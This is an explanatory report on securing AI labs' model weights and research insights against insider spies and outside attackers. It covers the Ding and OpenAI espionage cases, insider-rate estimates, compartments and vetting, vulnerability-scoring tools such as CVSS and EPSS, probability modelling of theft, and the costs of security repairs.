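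ISL2 seems to offer the most protection for the effort of any level in the table, because it removes most employees' access to the recipe and requires little beyond disciplined managers. But the example favors compartments, because Dr Chen needs only a summary. If the answer had depended on a detail that nobody thought to include, she might have spent weeks choosing the wrong data.

### The Google and OpenAI cases

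Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google cloud account, according to trial evidence reported in VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said the material described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

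Google took a long time to discover the theft. According to the March 2024 indictment, it noticed in early December 2023 that Ding had uploaded files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads only in late December, when it searched his past network activity after learning that he had presented himself as the head of a startup at an investor conference in Beijing. By then he had also downloaded the stolen material to his own computer.

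A limit on outgoing bandwidth would have made no difference. At roughly 3 kilobytes of text a page, 2,000 pages come to 6 megabytes, which would take less than a second to send under the 10-megabyte-a-second limit in the earlier invented example.

In January 2026, a federal jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the trade secret counts, which each carry up to ten years in prison, and the court scheduled sentencing for 1 September, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, who was by then appealing,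 according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, Google missed it for a year and a half. A more careful thief might have stayed hidden for longer, especially by not advertising for investors.

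The other case is still before the courts. On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested...*, 2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by 凤凰网.

Monitoring files and networks would not reveal a recorder that only stores audio. Finding one requires searching rooms, and searches can miss a device for years. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans did not discover the device until 1952.

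By the time of the arrest, the labs had started to recruit people with experience of espionage. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Financial Times investigation of November 2026 that reported these details. OpenAI also closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

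### How many insiders a lab should expect

*Security Forecast* (Dean, April 2025) is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following few years. Dean estimated that a useful theft of algorithmic insights would require only about 1 kilobyte a month, or fewer than 200 words, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights. Dean called the difference a factor of around a million, but the two figures give a factor of two billion.

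The kilobyte comes from Dean's definition of a serious leak, which is a tenth of the most important 10 kilobytes a lab produced in the past month. This is a convenient threshold more than a measurement. A training method may take thousands of lines of code to reproduce, and a kilobyte describing it may save a competent rival months or hardly any time. But even if a serious leak required a thousand times more data, that megabyte would still pass through any practical bandwidth limit.

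Dean assumed that about 1,000 people at the leading US company had broad access to its insights, rising to about 2,000 through 2026. Dean also assumed that 0.5 per cent of them were leaking secrets to the other side, as spies or under coercion, and that this rate would rise to 1 per cent in 2026. The initial rate was roughly that of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. These assumptions imply about five employees leaking secrets at first and about 20 in 2026.

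Dean forecast that US companies would reach SL3 for their weights in 2026, and the reviews reported in December placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. Dean also thought the companies were unlikely to make significant changes to office and staff security before the end of 2026. Given the turnstiles and the recruits from the CIA and FBI, the companies seem to have changed more than Dean expected, though perhaps not enough to stop a gang or company with $1 million to spend.

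The estimate of 20 compromised employees is much harder to check. The Ding and OpenAI cases amount to one conviction and one accusation, at different companies. Even Ding may not fit Dean's definition, since the court found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government. But successful spies don't appear in court records. The figure is no more than a reasonable guess based on a wartime weapons project, whose staff and enemies were very different from those of a software company.

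### Countermeasures and their costs

The cheapest countermeasure is probably a program that searches messages and documents for passwords and access keys. When it finds one, the lab has to cancel it, because anyone who read the message before it was deleted could still use it. Engineers lose some time to false alarms and to replacing keys that other systems depend on. The program must also be able to read everything it searches, so it belongs in the inventory. It will miss most insights, because ideas in plain English lack the recognisable form of a password.

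Deleting old messages sooner limits how much a thief can copy at once. Cutting retention from three years to 90 days shrinks the chat archive by about 92 per cent, if staff write at a steady rate. It does little against an attacker who reads messages as they arrive. Old messages also record why a team made a decision and which experiments failed, and the lab may need them to investigate a break-in or meet its legal duties in a lawsuit. Staff may save useful messages in private notes before they expire, leaving copies in less secure places. A lab can reduce both problems by moving decisions and results into a restricted archive before the chat is deleted.

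ISL2 mainly restricts channels to the people who need them. At ISL3, each compartment also has a codeword, a list of authorised people and software that monitors what crosses its boundary. The lists need constant updating because people change teams and projects merge. Researchers also have to wait for answers they could once have looked up, and two teams may unknowingly solve the same problem.

A shorter list of people with access makes it less likely that one of them is a spy. If each person has the same independent probability *p* of being compromised, the chance that a group of *n* people contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With Dean's two assumed rates, this gives:

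| People with access | Chance of at least one at 0.5 per cent | Chance of at least one at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 200 still leaves the lab more likely than not to have a spy among them. Much of the benefit comes from cutting below 200, but those cuts also hinder research the most. The formula underestimates the risk for very small groups, because a foreign service that knows only 20 people hold a secret can concentrate on those 20. It also doesn't account for what each person can see. Splitting 200 people into ten compartments of 20 wouldn't change the chance that one of them is a spy, but that spy would have access to much less.

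Vetting is meant to lower the rate itself. Background checks on new staff, which start at ISL3, help against impostors. Anthropic has told investors that people with false identities have applied for its jobs and that it expects more of them. But a check at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, who began copying files three years after he joined, when a Chinese startup was trying to recruit him. Catching someone like him requires thorough checks when people leave and continued monitoring, such as software that learns what each employee normally opens and flags unusual behaviour.

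Stricter vetting intrudes more on employees' private lives. At ISL4, staff have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure, get approval for foreign travel, and submit to searches when they leave secure rooms. Some good researchers would rather work elsewhere than accept these rules. The files that such a programme collects also create a risk, because a recruiter for a foreign intelligence service would want a list of employees' debts, affairs and foreign relatives. Attackers used a subcontractor's stolen credentials to break into the US Office of Personnel Management, which held background-check files on government employees.

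### Openness, and screening by nationality

The simplest argument for open discussion is that research goes faster when people can use each other's results. Improvements often come from combining work on data, training and hardware, and a researcher who knows only one of these may not see how they fit together. Colleagues can also learn from failed experiments, but they can't look for them in a compartment they don't know exists.

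Openness also helps staff catch errors. The owners of the deleted jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster noticed a problem that its monitoring had missed. Someone outside a project may recognise a faulty test or a dangerous combination of permissions because they have seen it before. Letting only 20 people read about a model's training limits who can object to it. Openness matters for safety as well as speed, since a lab's employees are often the only people able to notice that a model is behaving badly.

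The experts in the RAND study disagreed sharply about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Most on both sides accepted that strong security was needed and burdensome, so they disagreed about whether the insights were worth the burden. The panel was better qualified to judge security than AI research, since four of its 20 members had expertise in security engineering and three in human intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately leave each lab to decide which insights to protect.

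A sensible compromise is to restrict discussion of a few valuable, long-lasting methods and leave most other discussion open. Keeping passwords and details of unrepaired weaknesses out of general channels is an easier decision, because hardly anyone's research benefits from having them there.

Some people would go further and keep foreign nationals, or Chinese nationals in particular, away from sensitive work. The Star reports that federal and California law bar OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality. Policy researchers also warn that excluding foreign talent could seriously slow American AI, and by some measures China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security in 2024, said the company needed the best minds and that this "comes with some risks".

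The civil-liberties objection is that such screening punishes people for where they or their parents were born. It would punish many innocent people even if the suspicion behind it were partly right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab employs 300 foreign nationals and that all ten of its compromised employees are among them. Excluding the whole group would remove ten spies and 290 innocent people. In practice, it would also miss some spies, because foreign services recruit Americans too. Ana Montes spied for Cuba out of conviction, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow. Screening by ethnicity is worse, since it would also cast suspicion on citizens with no connection to a foreign state.

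Employees who feel suspected because of their origins also have less reason to report an approach from a foreign intelligence service, particularly one that threatens their relatives. A lab depends on those reports because it has few other ways to learn of coercion before secrets are leaked. It can avoid much of this harm by basing checks on people's access and behavior, and applying them equally to everyone in the same job.

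At ISL5, however, RAND's benchmark would limit certain insights to people cleared under one country's system, such as cleared US persons, and labs would not routinely share them with foreign nationals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this might require government help with clearance and vetting. A lab that adopted this rule would also need a legal basis for it and would have to find other work for many of the researchers who developed the insights.

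## Estimating how likely a weakness is to be exploited

Once a lab has an inventory of its weaknesses, it has to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit each one. This is easily confused with how much damage an attacker could do. For example, a flaw that gives complete control of a server is severe even if nobody ever exploits it, and an old password in a chat message looks minor but could still let an attacker in.

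For published vulnerabilities, a security team can look up much of the answer. For the other entries it has to make its own estimates.

### What the public tools measure

Five public tools are in common use or under discussion, and they answer different questions.

| Tool | Question | Result | Version in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe is the flaw? | A score from 0 to 10 | 4.0, from November 2023, though version 3 was still more widely used in 2025 |
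| EPSS | How likely is exploitation somewhere in the next 30 days? | A probability, updated daily | 5, from 15 June 2026 |
| CISA's catalogue | Do we know that someone has exploited it? | Listed or not listed | Updated as CISA learns of cases |
| SSVC | What should we do about it? | One of four instructions, in CISA's version | In use since 2019 |
| LEV | How likely is it that someone has already exploited it? | A probability | A proposal from May 2025 |

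To score a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an analyst records how an attacker can reach it, how complex the attack is, whether a user has to do something first, and what the attacker could read, change or shut down. A formula turns these answers into a number, and 9.0 or above counts as critical. The US standards agency NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

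Many teams still repair flaws in order of CVSS score, which works badly even as a way of sorting, because the scale has only 101 possible values and huge numbers of flaws tie. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, considered a team that could examine only 5 per cent of the flaws published between March and December 2025. Of the 1,919 flaws on its list, 1,678 would have been tied at 9.8, so the team would have needed another rule, such as taking the oldest first, to choose most of the list.

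The score also depends on who assigns it. One flaw published in December 2025 had a score of 9.9 after a week, from a provider other than NIST. By day 30 it had a score of 8.8 from NIST's database, and the lower score took it off the team's list. Attackers did exploit the flaw, and the US government added it to its catalogue in March 2026.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that security companies will observe someone trying to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Its inputs include the software's maker, the flaw's age, the wording of its description, and any published code for exploiting it. The company Empirical Security builds the model, and FIRST, an association of security teams, publishes the scores.

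The developers judge a repair policy by its effort (the share of all flaws repaired), its coverage (the share of exploited flaws repaired) and its efficiency (the share of repairs that fixed an exploited flaw). According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, a team that repaired every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would repair 50.7 per cent of flaws and cover 74.6 per cent of those exploited in the next 30 days, with an efficiency of about 6 per cent. If the team used EPSS to choose, it could get roughly the same coverage by repairing 6 per cent of flaws, with an efficiency of 47 per cent. For the 239,000 flaws compared, that is about 14,000 repairs instead of 121,000.

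The current version, version 5, should do better still. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, reports that it scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025.

Martinuz and Ceravolo gave version 4 a harder test. They took flaws 30 days after publication, removed those already known to be exploited, and counted how many of the rest entered the US government's catalogue over the next 180 days. Forty flaws from 2025 did. The top 5 per cent by EPSS included 16 of them and the top 5 per cent by CVSS included five, while a random 5 per cent would have included two on average. In the first quarter of 2026, the EPSS list included three of 11 and the CVSS list four, but breaking ties differently could reverse that order. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue were on neither list.

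EPSS therefore seems useful for choosing what to look at first, but a low score is only weak evidence that a flaw won't be exploited. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 20 per cent of the exploited flaws it examined had scored above 50 per cent before entering the catalogue, and concluded that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation. But 50 per cent is a very high threshold when only about one flaw in a thousand enters the catalogue in the period tested. A score of 10 per cent can be a good warning if most flaws score well below 1 per cent.

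### Known exploitation and decision trees

Evidence that attackers are using a flaw should override its EPSS score. The developers keep past exploitation out of the model's inputs because including it made the model good at recognising old attacks but worse at predicting new ones. As a result, EPSS can give a low score to a flaw that attackers are known to be using.

The main public record of exploited flaws is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Federal agencies must repair the flaws it lists by set deadlines. CISA lists an exploited flaw only if it has a CVE number, is relevant to government systems or critical infrastructure, and has an available fix or workaround. In December 2024 the catalogue had 1,228 entries, about 0.5 per cent of all published vulnerabilities. A lab can infer little from a flaw's absence,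 since CISA may not know about an attack or may consider the product out of scope.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. CERT/CC, a vulnerability research centre, developed it after criticising CVSS. In CISA's version, an analyst answers four questions:

- Is there no sign of exploitation, a public demonstration, or active exploitation?
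- Can an attacker automate the early steps of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
- Would the effect on the organisation's mission and the public's well-being be low, medium or high?

The answers lead to one of four instructions. "Track" means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means doing the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving managers and repairing the flaw sooner, and "Act" means involving the leadership and repairing it as soon as possible.

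Organisations can use different questions, and *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) points out that software makers and the companies that run the software need different trees. A lab could replace the question about mission with one about whether the flaw lies on an attack path to the weights. It could also apply the tree to a weakness without a CVE number, but the answer about exploitation would then nearly always be "none", which pulls the result towards "Track" however attractive the weakness is to a spy.

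How weaknesses rank depends heavily on the tool used. Koscinski and colleagues applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth system to 600 Microsoft flaws and found very little agreement about which were most urgent. Some of this disagreement is to be expected because the systems measure different things. A lab that averaged them would get a number with no clear meaning.

### From a monthly to a yearly probability

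EPSS scores cover 30 days, but labs plan repairs and budgets over longer periods, so they need to convert the scores. Suppose a flaw has a 5 per cent chance of exploitation each month. The chance that it goes twelve months without exploitation is 0.95¹², or about 0.54, so the chance of exploitation at some point in the year is about 46 per cent.

This conversion from a monthly to a yearly probability assumes that the months are independent, which they often aren't. The 5 per cent might mostly reflect doubt about whether the flaw is exploitable at all. If attackers will use it either every month or never, the yearly figure is still 5 per cent. At the other extreme, if exploitation could happen in at most one of the twelve months, the yearly figure is 60 per cent. The conversion also has to cover only the time the flaw will stay open. If the lab expects to repair it in three months, the probability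 is 14 per cent, assuming independence.

NIST's measure of "likely exploited vulnerabilities" (LEV) uses the same arithmetic to look backwards. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, divide a flaw's history into 30-day windows and take the EPSS score at the start of each, *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, reducing the last one if its window is incomplete. The probability that someone has already been observed exploiting the flaw is then:

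LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *e*ₙ)

One flaw in a WordPress plugin never had an EPSS score above 0.16 in its 20 windows, but its LEV was 0.70. If the EPSS scores are accurate, LEV is a minimum, because EPSS ignores past exploitation, which usually makes further exploitation more likely. If the scores are all slightly too high, or their errors are related, combining them enlarges the error. Mell and Spring acknowledge that LEV's margin of error is unknown.

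One suggested estimate for a published vulnerability is the highest of three numbers: its current EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it appears in a catalogue of known exploited flaws, such as CISA's. This is a reasonable default. LEV can't replace the catalogue, because even a list of every flaw with an LEV above 0.1 would include no more than 60 per cent of CISA's entries. Flaws with low probabilities are so numerous that a good number of them are exploited anyway.

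Compounding also magnifies the effect of changes to the EPSS model. On 15 June 2026, the day version 5 began, one flaw's score rose from 0.09 to 0.69 per cent, according to the score history on cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613*. If each score held for a year, the yearly probability would rise from about 1 to about 8 per cent, even though the flaw and the people who might exploit it probably had not changed. A lab should record the model version beside every score.

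### Why the scores fall short for espionage

A yearly figure of 46 per cent, even if correct, is the chance that someone, somewhere, tries to exploit the flaw. A lab wants to know the chance that someone uses the flaw to steal the lab's weights. That chance is far lower for most flaws, because most exploitation is aimed at other targets, though it could be higher for a few.

The EPSS model is trained on data from sensors that a small number of security companies run for their customers. An attack on thousands of companies will trip many of these sensors. If a state uses a flaw once, against one lab, the sensors may record nothing, and the model is then trained to treat similar flaws as unlikely to be exploited. The error is worst for the quietest attackers, who are also the hardest for a lab to stop. The sensors also count failed attempts as well as successful ones, so a flaw that criminals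 try everywhere without success can rank above one that a spy used successfully.

EPSS and CISA's catalogue cover only flaws with CVE numbers, so they leave out zero-days known only to the attacker and weaknesses in staffing and permissions. The catalogue also leaves out published flaws that attackers are using if there is no fix or workaround yet.

The public tools still matter to a lab, because a state that can get in through an old, unrepaired flaw has no reason to use a zero-day. Less capable attackers depend on such flaws even more. A sensible rule is to move an entry up the list if its score is high, but never to move an entry down for a low score if it lies on a path to the weights.

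### Estimating by attacker and by step

For the other weaknesses, the estimate has to start with a particular attacker, because the likelihood of exploitation depends on whether the attacker is, say, a teenager or an intelligence service. RAND's five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5, are convenient because RAND's experts have already judged what each class can do.

RAND's capability table scores each of the 38 attack vectors from 1 to 5 for each of five attacker classes. The score is a rough measure of how likely a single operation using that vector is to succeed. It depends on whether the target has the weakness, whether the attackers can exploit it, and whether they are willing to accept the cost and risk. A 1 means the vector is probably infeasible. The experts scored the vectors, saw the provisional results, suggested changes, and then debated them in workshops. RAND set aside any opinion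 that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class could not do something it had already done.

A lab can use the table to rule attackers out and to check its own judgement, but it can't read the scores as percentages. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company at SL1, so most will be too high for a lab with much better defences. They also cover only a single operation, so they understate the risk from repeated attempts. Five independent operations, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one success. The scores are especially uncertain for side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signals that equipment leaks, and for access to large stocks of zero-days, because the experts disagreed so much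 about both.

A team can estimate a probability by breaking the attack into steps. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware by OC3 attackers and disruption of infrastructure by OC4 attackers. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. They divided the attempt into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

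Murray and colleagues first used past cases and reports on known groups to estimate each factor for attackers who made little or no use of AI. For one of the nine models, nine security experts then estimated how far AI would change each factor. The experts gave ranges, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the results. It drew a random value for every factor from an expert's ranges, calculated the total, and repeated this many times. The researchers ran the draws for each expert separately and then pooled them, so that disagreement between experts widened the final range.

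The same method works for a single entry in a lab's inventory. The example here is the supplier's monitoring tool described earlier, which can read the backups of an unreleased model's checkpoints. All the numbers below are invented, and each range is meant to contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Factor, for OC3 attackers | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year through this supplier | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
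| Chance of taking over the tool's account | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of then finding and opening the checkpoints | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Chance of then copying them out before anyone stops it | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying the middle values gives about a 1.8 per cent chance of theft in a year. Multiplying all the low values gives 0.1 per cent and all the high values 23 per cent, but it is very unlikely that every estimate is wrong in the same direction. A simulation that treats the errors as independent gives a range of roughly 0.4 to 7 per cent. Its average is about 2.6 per cent, which is higher than the middle value because the range extends further above that value than below it. The average is the right number for calculating expected loss.

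The table also shows that better information would help most with the number of attempts, which is the most uncertain factor and has a ninefold range. In the study by Murray and colleagues, experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers also varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. A red team can test whether the account gives access to the checkpoints, but it can't find out how many gangs are interested in the supplier.

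Experts get better at estimating only if someone checks their estimates against what happened. Thefts of weights are probably too rare to learn from, so a lab has to score predictions about smaller events, such as whether the red team will reach the backup store by Friday. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the red team succeeds, an expert who said 70 per cent scores 0.09 and one who said 20 per cent scores 0.64. An expert who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. After a few dozen predictions, the lab can give more weight to the experts who score well, though someone who is good at predicting a red team may be no better than others at predicting a foreign intelligence service.

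Language models could supply estimates more cheaply. The models that Murray and colleagues tested gave probabilities close to those of the human experts. When estimating quantities, however, they often predicted a much smaller effect from AI than the experts did, and they were more certain, especially about highly capable AI. A lab that relied on these estimates could underestimate attackers and be too confident in the result.

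### How AI has changed the estimates

The number of published vulnerabilities rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). By mid-November 2026, the year's total had passed 100,000, more than twice that of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security company VulnCheck, which Clubic cited, attributes most of the surge to AI and says attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of vulnerabilities, much the same share as before.

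Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays steady, the number exploited rises with the total. At 1.4 per cent, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones, over twice as many as the same rate would give for 2025. The share for 2026 may also rise, because attackers have had less than a year to exploit that year's flaws. Mell and Spring estimated that 1.5 per cent of the flaws published since March 2023 had been exploited by January 2025, compared with 4.7 per cent of those published since February 2022. The scores behind the second figure are less accurate.

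The flood of reported vulnerabilities has also made the public data less complete. In April 2026 NIST gave up its aim of analysing every published vulnerability and stopped routinely scoring the severity of those already scored by the organisations that assigned their CVE numbers (The Hacker News, 2026). Other providers had already supplied about three-quarters of the CVSS scores that Martinuz and Ceravolo used for 2025. When they removed those scores, the CVSS list for 2025 included one flaw that was later exploited instead of five. CVSS users therefore depend heavily on scores from many organisations, and nobody guarantees that those scores are consistent.

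AI has also changed attackers' costs. Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that an attack is profitable for a criminal if the profit from each victim, multiplied by the number of victims, exceeds the cost of finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 companies use a product and a criminal could make $1,000 from each. An attack that costs $200,000 to develop would lose money. If AI cuts that cost to $20,000, the same attack makes a profit of $30,000.

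Criminals used to concentrate on popular software for this reason, so obscure products were fairly safe. A lab uses many obscure products, including software from small suppliers and tools its own engineers wrote. Any estimate that is low because nobody was expected to look for flaws in a product now needs to be redone.

A flaw that cost $200,000 was already worthwhile for a state that wanted a particular lab's weights, since a single victim could repay the whole cost. Cheaper flaws let such a state run more operations at once and let attackers with smaller budgets use the same methods. AI can also reduce the work of finding people to pressure, which used to take a person weeks of reading through thousands of stolen messages. Carlini and colleagues had a language model search the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, and without human help it found evidence of an executive's affair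 that a blackmailer could have used.

AI's effect varies with the type of attack. In seven of the nine models by Murray and colleagues, the AI of 2025 increased the estimated total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. AI helped most with getting into a system, running code there and causing damage. The models didn't consistently show it helping amateurs more than experts. These results cover many victims and types of harm, so a lab can't copy the percentages. But they suggest that a lab should revise its estimate for each step of an attack separately, since multiplying every estimate by the same number would exaggerate some risks and understate others.

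*Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) offers a simpler method. An analyst gives each of four attack steps a score of 0 if ready-made AI tools exist for it, 1 if there is data to train one, 2 if an attacker could generate such data automatically, and 3 otherwise. The flaw's overall score is the lowest of the four. The criteria are clear, but taking the minimum seems wrong for estimating probability. An attacker has to complete every step, so one that AI makes easy doesn't help much if another remains nearly impossible. General-purpose models also now help with so many tasks that most flaws would probably score 0. Mehra and colleagues say the method still needs testing against real data.

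All these estimates go out of date quickly. The study by Murray and colleagues used models much weaker than today's, and RAND's scores are older still. A lab should date its estimates and review them whenever a much better model becomes available, starting with the steps that depended on scarce human skill.

### The objection of false precision

Many security professionals distrust numbers of this kind. Nobody has data on how often OC4 attackers steal model weights, so a figure like 1.8 per cent is a guess that looks more precise than it is. Managers may treat it as a measurement, and a team can adjust four uncertain inputs until the result supports what it already wanted to do. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

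A lab that chooses which weakness to repair first is implicitly judging how likely each one is to be exploited, even if it never writes down an estimate. If two repairs cost the same and would prevent equally harmful thefts, a team that makes one first is acting as if that weakness were at least as likely to be exploited as the other, leaving aside attackers who would switch to another route. Writing down the estimate lets colleagues object to it. A number is easier to dispute than a word, since two people who both call a risk "high" may have 5 and 50 per cent in mind. Murray and colleagues say they published their numerical estimates partly so that experts could find exactly where they disagree.

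The reply is right, but its supporters sometimes overstate what it proves. Ranking one weakness above another implies only that it is more likely to be exploited, which is a much weaker claim than a specific estimate such as 1.8 per cent. The ranges are therefore more useful than the middle values. If one weakness has a range of 0.4 to 7 per cent and another has a range of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, the first clearly ranks higher despite the uncertainty. If the second range were 1 to 5 per cent, the estimates would give no good reason to put either first, and the order should depend on the cost of the repairs.

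Rating weaknesses "high, medium and low" or from 1 to 5 hides how much their probabilities differ. A weakness rated 4 could be twice as likely to be exploited as one rated 2, or a hundred times as likely, yet people add and average the scores anyway. A rough percentage with a range that reflects the uncertainty is easier to correct, because the next red-team exercise can show that one of the steps behind it was wrong.

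## Pricing the repair and the loss

To compare weaknesses, a lab also needs to know what each repair would cost and how much harm a theft would do. It will greatly underestimate both if it counts only what it pays for directly.

### What a repair costs

The obvious costs of a repair are engineers' time, equipment, and running costs such as licences, guards and staff to answer alarms. A repair may also slow researchers down or delay the training or release of a model. These delays don't appear on an invoice, but they are often why research managers resist a repair that looks cheap.

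Small inconveniences add up. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new approval step takes ten minutes a day from each of 500 researchers, who each cost the lab $500,000 a year. Ten minutes is about 2 per cent of an eight-hour day, so the lab loses the work of about ten people, worth about $5 million a year.

Lost salaries understate the cost of a repair if a release depends on the researchers' work. If the repair slows the researchers to 90 per cent of their normal speed, a 36-week project takes 40 weeks. The lab should then count the four-week delay and leave out the lost salaries, because including both would count the same harm twice.

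Even specialists disagree about how disruptive a security measure would be. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting how fast systems with access to the weights can send out data. Some thought a limit would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it would severely harm it. A lab can partly settle this by measuring its normal traffic before choosing a limit.

### The price of a week's delay

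Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, or about $1.56 billion a week (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). The company reportedly told investors that it made $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter, or $1.29 billion a week (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*).

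A late release mainly postpones growth, because customers keep paying for the existing models, so neither number is the cost of a week's delay. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), the run rate rose by $10 billion in October, or about $2.3 billion a week. If growth stopped for one week and then resumed, the company would earn about $43 million less in each later week, until it caught up.

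The rest of the calculation uses invented assumptions. Suppose that the new model accounts for a quarter of the growth, that the company catches up after 13 weeks, and that it spends half of its revenue on serving customers. A week's delay then costs about $70 million, or $420,000 an hour. A repair that takes ten engineers a month, at $500,000 a year each, also costs about $420,000. If that repair holds up a release by two hours, the delay costs more than the engineering.

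Delays to training cost money even when they don't hold up a release. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of it by the end of 2030. That averages about $2.1 billion a week, though the company probably spends less now than it will later. At the average rate, leaving a twentieth of the capacity idle for a week would waste about $100 million. If the idle machines also delay a release, the lab should count only the larger of the two costs, idle capacity or the delayed release, because they overlap.

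A repair causes expensive delay only when important work has to wait for it. The same repair may cause no delay if engineers do it between training runs or while a new data centre is being built. The security team should therefore ask for two cost estimates, one for making the repair now and one for making it at the next convenient time.

### A patch, login keys and an isolated cluster

RAND's benchmarks call for frequent software updates and hardware login keys at SL2 and a completely isolated network for the weights at SL5, but they don't include the costs. The table below uses invented figures for a lab with 5,000 employees. The salary is still $500,000, and a week's delay still costs $70 million.

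| Cost in the first year | Patching a server | Hardware login keys | Isolating the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | $9,000 | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Equipment | None | $500,000 | $300 million |
| Running costs | None | $100,000 | $30 million |
| Slower work | None | $5.2 million | Counted as delay |
| Delay | Up to $420,000 | None | $280 million |
| Total | $9,000 to $429,000 | $6.3 million | $660 million |

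The patch takes four days of an engineer's time. It costs far more if it also interrupts, for an hour, a training run that a release depends on. Most of the estimated cost of the keys comes from the assumption that each employee loses one minute a day using them. If the keys replace codes that people had to copy from their phones, they may save time instead, and the total falls to about $1 million.

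The cost of isolation is by far the least certain, because isolation can change how a lab trains its models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what isolation might involve. It is a preliminary draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI labs, data centre operators and government specialists. In the draft, the network has no connection to the outside world, and the weights stay within it in "weight enclaves", each confined to one building and running only approved code. Any transfer too large for an enclave's bandwidth limit has to travel on an encrypted storage device.

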